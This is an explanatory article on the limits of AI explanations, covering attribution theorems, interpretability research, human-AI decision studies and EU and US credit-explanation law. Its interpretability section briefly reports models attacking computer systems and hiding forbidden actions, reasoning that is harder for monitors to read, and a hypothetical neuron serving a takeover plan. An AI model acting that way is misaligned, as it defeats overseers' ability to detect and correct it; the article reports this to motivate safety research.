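Suppose that a model checks contracts for the words "signed" and "dated". It answers 1, a warning, when exactly one of the two words is present, and 0 otherwise. One contract contains both words, so the model answers 0. Shapley values add the words to an empty text in every order and average the changes:

| Order | Change from "signed" | Change from "dated" |
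|---|---|---|
| "signed", then "dated" | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| "dated", then "signed" | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Both words score zero, yet deleting either one changes the answer to 1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives both words zero if we write the model as *s* + *d* − 2*sd*, where *s* and *d* are 1 when the words are present. A model that ignores both words and answers 0 to every contract would get the same scores, so a reader can't tell the two models apart from the scores alone.

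Leave-one-out gives each word a score of −1. As with "not good", these scores are correct for deleting either word alone but wrong for deleting both, which leaves the answer at 0.

In a better explanation, each word adds 1 and having both subtracts 2. The explanation can also be a sentence, such as "The model gives a warning when exactly one of the two words is present." A sentence can also describe rules for longer lists, where scores for pairs are no longer enough. For example, if a model answers 1 whenever an odd number of ten listed words is present, one sentence describes it completely, while an exact set of scores needs 1,023 numbers, one for every combination of those words.

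People who say that a task cannot be explained may mean that word scores cannot express the model's reason, that no short explanation could be completely faithful, or only that nobody has found one yet. These claims need different evidence. A single example like the contract checker is enough to show that word scores can fail. Ruling out every short explanation requires a proof that covers all of them. A record of failed attempts supports the third claim, but only until someone finds an explanation that works.

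### Scores that reveal nothing about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

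The proof treats the user of an explanation as someone testing a hypothesis. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. The applicant sees only the attribution scores and needs a rule for deciding. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability of correctly deciding "raise", for whichever model gives the rule the most trouble among those where the output would rise.
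- Sensitivity is the probability of correctly deciding "lower", for whichever model gives the rule the most trouble among those where the output would fall.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both numbers, and always deciding "raise" gives 1 and 0, so the sum is 1 either way. According to the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum.

The proof uses models that depend on a single feature, such as income. For these models, completeness and linearity require the score for income to equal the output at the applicant's income minus the output at the baseline. Three invented models show the consequences.

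| Model | Output at the applicant's income | Effect of slightly more income | Output at the baseline | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Raises it | 0 | +1 |
| B | 1 | Lowers it | 0 | +1 |
| C | 1 | Raises it | 3 | −2 |

Models A and B have the same score, but the applicant should do opposite things under each. Model C can behave exactly like model A at every income near the applicant's and still get a very different score, because the two models differ at the baseline, which is far from the incomes the applicant asked about.

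The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its real one, with some of the baseline outside that range. It also assumes that the user cannot rule out models whose output bends between the baseline and the real input, as model B's does. Ordinary neural networks can represent such bends. The scores are reliable for linear models, which cannot.

Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst-case model, so the theorem doesn't show how often scores mislead people about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. One of their examples is the family *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, a small increase in *x* raises the output if *a* is above 0.5. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score for *x* is 0.25*a* − 1, which is positive only if *a* is above 4. For every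 model with *a* between 0.5 and 4, about 31 per cent of the family, the score is negative even though increasing *x* would raise the output.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

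None of the datasets was text, and the theorem does not strictly cover the usual question about a heat map, which is whether deleting a word would change the output. A word is either present or absent, so it has no range of nearby values. The contract checker example covers part of what the theorem leaves out. Any rule based only on the checker's two zero attributions must give the same verdict for the checker, where deletions matter, and for the model that always answers 0, where they don't. Its specificity and sensitivity therefore can't add up to more than 1 here either. The warning about Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also applies to deleting words, unless the user can rule out models like the checker.

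This matters because people do read zeros as proof of no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

Nothing in the theorem depends on whether the number to explain is a classifier's logit or the log-probability of a generated word, so it gives no reason to think that generated text is harder to explain than a label. (In mixture-of-experts models, Integrated Gradients loses its completeness and the theorem no longer applies to it, but that hardly makes its scores more trustworthy.)

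### Asking the model directly

A user with a specific question can often answer it by running the model again. Testing the effect of deleting one word takes one extra run, while testing every combination of ten words takes 1,024 runs.

Features with many possible values have to be tested by sampling. Suppose the output can never change by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 could move the output by 0.01. If it could, the output must differ from its present value over at least a fifth of that range, because the feature has to change by at least 0.01 to move the output that far. Testing eleven random values from that range would then detect a change more than 91 per cent of the time, and would never give a false alarm if the feature has no effect.

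The number of model runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. Gradients take much less compute, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they can always show whether a smooth model is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough, a task at which SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail. The proof does not cover deleting a word, because that is not a very small change.

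Running the model repeatedly can also help where explanation scores that vary continuously fail. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods with such scores can give bad advice near a point where the advice should reverse. Suppose a lender's model rejects loans between £10,000 and £30,000 and approves all others. Someone asking for £19,000 should ask for less, and someone asking for £21,000 should ask for more. A score that changes continuously from "less" to "more" has to pass through zero in between. An applicant at that point would be advised to change nothing, even though either a small enough or a large enough loan would be approved. Running the model with a few different amounts would reveal both options.

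### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Another impossibility result concerns features that carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their importance over a whole dataset. They would like such a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts the feature that the model relies on more above the one it relies on less.
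- It is stable if it stays the same when someone trains the model again with different random numbers.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

Suppose that "great" and "loved" nearly always appear together in favourable reviews, and that two training runs produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mainly on "great" and the other mainly on "loved". No method of ranking the words by importance can then be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts a different word first for each classifier, a stable one keeps the same order for both, and a complete one allows no ties.

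The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, and Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof-checking language Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In their example credit model, the applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. Over 20 training runs, SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

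The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models, after which fewer than 1 per cent of rankings flip. The averages are stable because they give interchangeable features nearly equal scores. Averaging suits someone who wants to know which features are useful for the task, whichever model they train.

Averaging word importances across models can mislead someone who wants to understand one deployed model. If "great" and "loved" have importances of 0.6 and 0.2 in one classifier and 0.2 and 0.6 in another, the average is 0.4 for each. A company that uses the first classifier would conclude from the average that the two words matter equally, although its own classifier relies mostly on "great". For this company, the ranking should change with the model. That change is a problem only if the company wants the explanation to remain true after the next training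 run.

The result could affect any task with redundant inputs, whatever the form of the output. Long texts such as medical records are an obvious case, because they often repeat information. But averaging over 25 models is realistic only for small models, since training a large language model 25 times just to explain it would take too much compute.

### Simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere

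The results so far concern attribution scores and rankings, but the contract checker shows that a one-sentence explanation can succeed where scores fail. Some researchers cover every kind of explanation by measuring how long an explanation has to be. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A text that repeats the digits 01 a million times is long but has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it.

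Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. He proves that if the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer.

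The theorem guarantees only a very small amount of error. An explanation could be right about every review anyone will ever write and wrong about one string of random characters. A large model also isn't necessarily complex, since a network with billions of parameters might compute nothing more than the odd-number rule above.

To approximate any function whose output does not change too steeply, Rao also divides the possible inputs into a grid and records one output per cell. With ten divisions for each input, two inputs require 100 cells and twenty inputs require 10²⁰. Rao gives this growth as one reason models with many inputs are hard to explain. But a shorter explanation may still exist, because the method shows only that a grid of that size is enough. For example, if the model ignores nineteen of its twenty inputs, ten cells are enough.

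Explanations that cover only some inputs can be much simpler, as Rao also argues. For the sentiment classifier in the "not good" example, a complete explanation for reviews without "not" is that "good" adds 2 points, and for reviews with "not" it is that "good" subtracts 1 point. Each explanation is exactly right as long as the reader knows which reviews it covers, but a heat map rarely comes with that information.

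Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. A guarantee of one wrong output would not support this conclusion, because one error among trillions of inputs is negligible.

### How long a completely faithful explanation must be

A more demanding theorem takes into account how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. They prove that four things cannot occur together: a task with complex outputs, a model that performs well, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. For input *x* and output *y*, measured in bits,

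−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *E* + 2 log₂(*E* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

*Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the output *y* given the input *x*. The first term, the log-perplexity, is therefore small when the model predicts the output well. *E* is the length of the explanation, *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, and *c* is the same constant for every model, input and output. Averaging both sides over many inputs and outputs gives the result for a whole task.

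The proof uses an explanation to compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. If the model gives *y* probability *Q*(*y*|*x*), the code for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their total length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

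The implications for a task depend on where its outputs come from. The table applies the inequality, without the constant and the small logarithmic term, to five cases in which the model performs as well as possible.

| Output | Shortest program, given the input | Log-perplexity | Minimum length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two labels | About 0 bits | About 0 bits | None |
| 1,000 digits copied from the prompt | About 0 | About 0 | None |
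| The first 1,000 digits of π | About 0 | About 0 | None |
| 1,000 random digits memorised in training | 3,300 | About 0 | 3,300 bits |
| 1,000 digits that the model picks at random | 3,300 | 3,300 | None |

The bound is trivial for a single decision with two possible labels. One tiny program prints "positive" and another prints "negative", so the length of the shortest program never exceeds a constant, however difficult the text or large the model. A completely faithful explanation in this sense is also easy to write. "Positive, with a probability of 0.96" fully describes the model's output for a review, given enough decimal places, but it doesn't include a reason for that output, which is what people usually want from an explanation.

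The bound can grow when the output is text, but only in proportion to the text's length, because a program can always just print the text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the bound for a 100-token answer is at most about 1,700 bits plus a constant. That is about 240 characters at 7 bits each, which is shorter than a typical 100-token answer. For a 10,000-token answer, the bound could be up to 100 times as large. The real minimum may be far higher, but this theorem does not establish that.

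At the other extreme, a model's own file is a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small model, with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each, is 56 billion bits long. A person reading day and night at an ordinary speed reads about 4 billion bits a year, so the file would take about 14 years to read. The shortest completely faithful explanation of an answer is somewhere between a few hundred characters and the length of that file, and the theorem rules out almost none of that range.

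The bound is more useful for classifiers when a single explanation has to cover all their decisions. The same argument works if the input is a list of a million reviews and the output is the list of their labels. Suppose the classifier is almost certain of every label, and no program shorter than 500,000 bits could produce the labels from the reviews. A completely faithful explanation of the classifier then needs nearly 500,000 bits, or about 70,000 characters. Whether an explanation covers one decision or the model's whole behaviour can therefore matter more than whether the output is a label or a text.

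The other rows of the table distinguish cases that are easy to confuse. Recalling an arbitrary fact from training can require a longer explanation than copying it from a supplied document, because the explanation has to contain the fact. Random digits are unpredictable but easy to explain, because "each digit is equally likely" is a completely faithful explanation. The digits of π also have a short explanation, but nobody could check it without a long calculation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure ignores computing time. Difficult maths problems might have short explanations that no reader could follow to the end.

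Nobody can calculate the bound for a real task, because no method can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that ordinary language tasks have high complexity. Their evidence is that programs did not generate text well until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can do it. The theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations and sets no limit on those that are slightly wrong. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg had already recommended aiming for sufficient faithfulness, for simpler reasons.

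### Attempts to explain whole networks

None of these theorems shows that a particular chatbot answer lacks a short and useful explanation. The evidence that such explanations are hard to find comes mostly from people who have tried to find them. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts together produce behaviour. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also begun to study models at different levels of abstraction, rather than only through their smallest parts.

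Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A team can address these problems with partial explanations, such as a tool that detects one kind of unwanted behaviour from the model's internal activity.

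Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. These changes by two leading teams are good evidence that full explanations are difficult and slow to produce with current methods, but not that they are impossible, since both teams also had to weigh the value of other work.

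Some researchers have become more optimistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that networks seem opaque largely because researchers have used poor tools. One well-known neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed like an arbitrary mix. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

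He then examined GPT-2 XL, an early text generator with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. His preliminary figure for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, was about 90 per cent, but there he counted "neuron poles" rather than neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

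Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee understanding all of it. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The contract checker has a small version of the same problem. Someone could know exactly what "signed" and "dated" mean and still not know that the model gives a warning only when one of them is missing.

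## How explanations affect people's decisions

When a fact-checker sees a model's verdict on a claim, an explanation is useful if it helps them accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones. Faithfulness tests can't measure this because they don't involve people. Experiments with people have mostly found that explanations make participants agree with a model more often, whether or not it is right.

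### Measuring whether an explanation helps

The most direct measure of an explanation's effect is how accurate people's decisions are when they see both the model's answer and the explanation. Researchers compare this with the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, and people who see the model's answer without an explanation. If people working with the model do better than either alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

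Researchers also measure reliance, which is how often people accept the model's right and wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. People's accuracy can rise even when overreliance gets worse. Take a hypothetical case in which explanations raise people's acceptance of right answers from 75 to 90 per cent, and of wrong answers from 50 to 80 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, people's accuracy would rise only if the model were right more than two-thirds of the time.

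| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People who see only the model's answer | 70% | 62.5% |
| People who also see an explanation | 76% | 55% |
| Model alone | 80% | 50% |

The explanations seem to help with the better model, although people now catch only a fifth of the model's errors instead of half. They would do even better if they accepted every answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that most earlier studies reporting a benefit used models much more accurate than people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model's answers and explanations. The model alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

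*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging people's reliance on a model by whether its advice turned out to be right. Suppose a lender follows a model's recommendation to approve two identical loan applications, and only one borrower repays. By the usual definition, the lender relied on the model appropriately in one case and overrelied on it in the other, even though the applications were the same. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the lender had good reason to expect the model to judge the applications better than the lender could.

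A third measure is how well people can predict the model's output, for example on a changed input. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates this from judging whether an answer is correct. Someone who knows that a classifier labels every review containing "masterpiece" as positive can predict the label for any such review, but still has to read the review to find out whether the label is right.

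### Why a faithful explanation can fail its reader

A classifier might wrongly label this review positive: "The effects are wonderful and the cast is charming, but I wanted to leave after an hour." A faithful heat map would highlight "wonderful" and "charming", the words that drove the output. They are also believable reasons for a positive label, so a reader who looks only at them will probably accept the mistake.

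Conversely, readers may reject a correct label if the heat map shows that the model based it on something irrelevant, such as the director's name. More careful readers will ignore the explanation and read the whole review, so the explanation saves them no time.

A faithful explanation shows why the model gave its answer, but someone making a single decision mainly needs to know whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld therefore argue that faithfulness matters little in this case, and that even an unfaithful explanation will do if it lets the person check the answer. Similarly, a proof can convince a reader even if the mathematician first guessed the theorem. They accept that faithful explanations are useful for debugging and auditing, which concern the model itself, and may help people learn over time what a model can do.

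### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with models about as accurate as people, so that people would gain little by blindly following the model. They recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlights from LIME. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

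On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the model was right 84 per cent of the time. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when people also saw highlights. Results were similar on the other two tasks, where explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations of the model's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that its mistakes there were obvious enough to make people wary. They also tried highlighting evidence for the other label whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less in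 those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Explanations could in theory have helped more than they did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review data and a study of deceptive texts, and calculated that using explanations ideally could have improved accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 per cent compared with seeing only the model's prediction.

Explanations written by language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, along with a supposed chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The chatbot's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages people's accuracy over the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

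| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources helped people tell them apart. Accuracy was low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the chatbot's wrong answers often seemed more likely to be correct than its right ones.

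An explanation can also help people spot a wrong answer when it contradicts itself. In one example, the explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. People were more accurate when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation like this than with a consistent one.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was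 right or wrong, but the effect was small. The differences between groups accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how much people relied on it.

People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations help them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated how well different texts helped them understand how a model had reached its answer. They rated the model's reasoning traces lowest, with 56.5 per cent of responses calling them helpful, and gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model generated separately, after the answer. People became worse at noticing wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

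*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with a model's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, even when they later worked alone.

### What the pooled results can show

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the largest summary of this research, used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found a shortfall of 0.23.

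The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bansal and colleagues, because people who simply accept more answers from a better model also do better than they would alone, as in the invented example above. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Their own checks of the AI agents' work were also small.

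### When checking is cheaper than solving

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall if the advice was wrong.

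In small mazes, showing people the path did not reduce overreliance, because solving the maze took little more effort than checking the path. It did not clearly help in medium-sized mazes either, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The estimated difference there was 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's scale, where 0 means no effect, compared with 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) in the small mazes.

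The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path, but they were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

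Vasconcelos and colleagues think many of the results with text were disappointing because the explanations were hard to check. Checking a written explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so people either do the task themselves or trust the model. Mazes are an unusually clean test of this idea because anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall, while few explanations of text are so easy to check.

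### The verification argument

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations lead to complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either one alone, only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compared 29 experiments from earlier studies. Complementary performance occurred in all 5 experiments where they judged that the explanation made verification possible, but in only 3 of the other 24. In those 3, people did not need the explanations to achieve it.

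The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments already knowing the results. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for law-school questions. The experiments also differ in their tasks, models and participants, any of which might explain part of the pattern. The maze experiments are better evidence because they varied the explanation while keeping the task the same. They also narrow the claim, because a highlighted path makes the answer verifiable even in a small maze but reduced overreliance only where it saved people a lot of work.

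For text, the argument depends on whether a highlighted passage settles the question. The table applies it to several tasks.

| Question | What the tool highlights | Does this settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Einstein born? | "born in Ulm", in a trusted source | Yes |
| Is this film review positive? | Its most favourable sentence | No, the rest may outweigh it |
| Is this hotel review fake? | The words that influenced the model | No, most readers don't know what gives a fake away |
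| Will this student pass? | The hours spent studying | No, nothing in the record makes the result certain |
| Does this contract lack a termination clause? | The clause most like one | No, the reader has to check the whole contract |

A highlighting method could therefore be equally faithful on the first two tasks and still help people only with the first. The last row shows that a passage can prove that a text contains something, but not that the text lacks it. Fok and Weld note the same limit in mazes, where one blocked path does not prove there is no way out.

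*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared source passages and written explanations on a single task. Participants checked details that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group had only the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted detail, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why the detail was appropriate.

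People who saw the paragraphs judged the answers faster than those with the full article, and about as accurately. The written explanations also saved time, but people who saw them missed more errors. This problem seemed worse for complex answers.

This supports the verification argument, and also the claim that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. BM25, the classic word-matching formula, chose the paragraphs without any access to the model's reasoning, so they explained nothing about how the model had reached its answer. They helped because readers could compare the answer with the source. The comparison is hard on written explanations, however, because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. (It sometimes pointed out the error anyway.)

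### Evidence beside the explanation

Written explanations may be less risky when people can also easily see the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess a model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence score. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

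| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every evidence document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used correct or wrong verdicts, although people rated them as more helpful than the verdict alone. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. Those who trusted the model less tended to use the evidence more.

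In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased overreliance, and when a source was available, people clicked on it only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Warren and colleagues put the evidence next to the verdict and quoted it directly in their explanations, so checking took less effort. This may be why overreliance did not increase. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment didn't test how people would behave without it. The experiment was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, and could easily have missed a difference as small as the 4 points between the first and last columns for wrong verdicts.

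The clearest effect of the explanations was that people opened fewer documents. Several participants said that comparing an explanation with the evidence helped them spot the model's mistakes, but this works only if people read the evidence. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could mislead people by quoting evidence selectively or out of context, and that this would be harder to notice in longer documents.

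## What the law requires of an explanation

In the EU and the US, the law gives someone who is refused a loan a right to some account of how the lender decided. They can't check the refusal against a source, because no document proves whether they would have repaid. None of the rules below requires or forbids word scores, but each limits what a lender can achieve with them.

### The EU's data protection law

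Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

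The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

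The CJEU held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, the Austrian court may find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This standard differs from the view of an expert for the Austrian court, who thought that the agency should disclose its formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

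The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, not merely plausible. But the judgment sets no test of faithfulness, and the woman may never see the evidence needed for one. If the agency considers information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. A country cannot exempt trade secrets in advance.

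Lenders often buy a score from another company and make the final decision themselves. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the court ruled in 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. These rights remain in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the changes were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

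### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, the affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include judging people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

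Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An academic commentary from AlgoSoc therefore expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk. The Omnibus also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Every system that a private lender uses today seems to qualify. The most likely reading is that a person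 refused a loan in December 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 86, although neither the postponement nor the exemption mentions that article by name and a court could disagree.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less detail but covers nearly every refusal of consumer credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

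The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. This too requires the explanation to be faithful. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

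It also accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. These amount to feature attribution with two baselines. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant has 75.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
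|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 38 | 8 | 55 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 10 |

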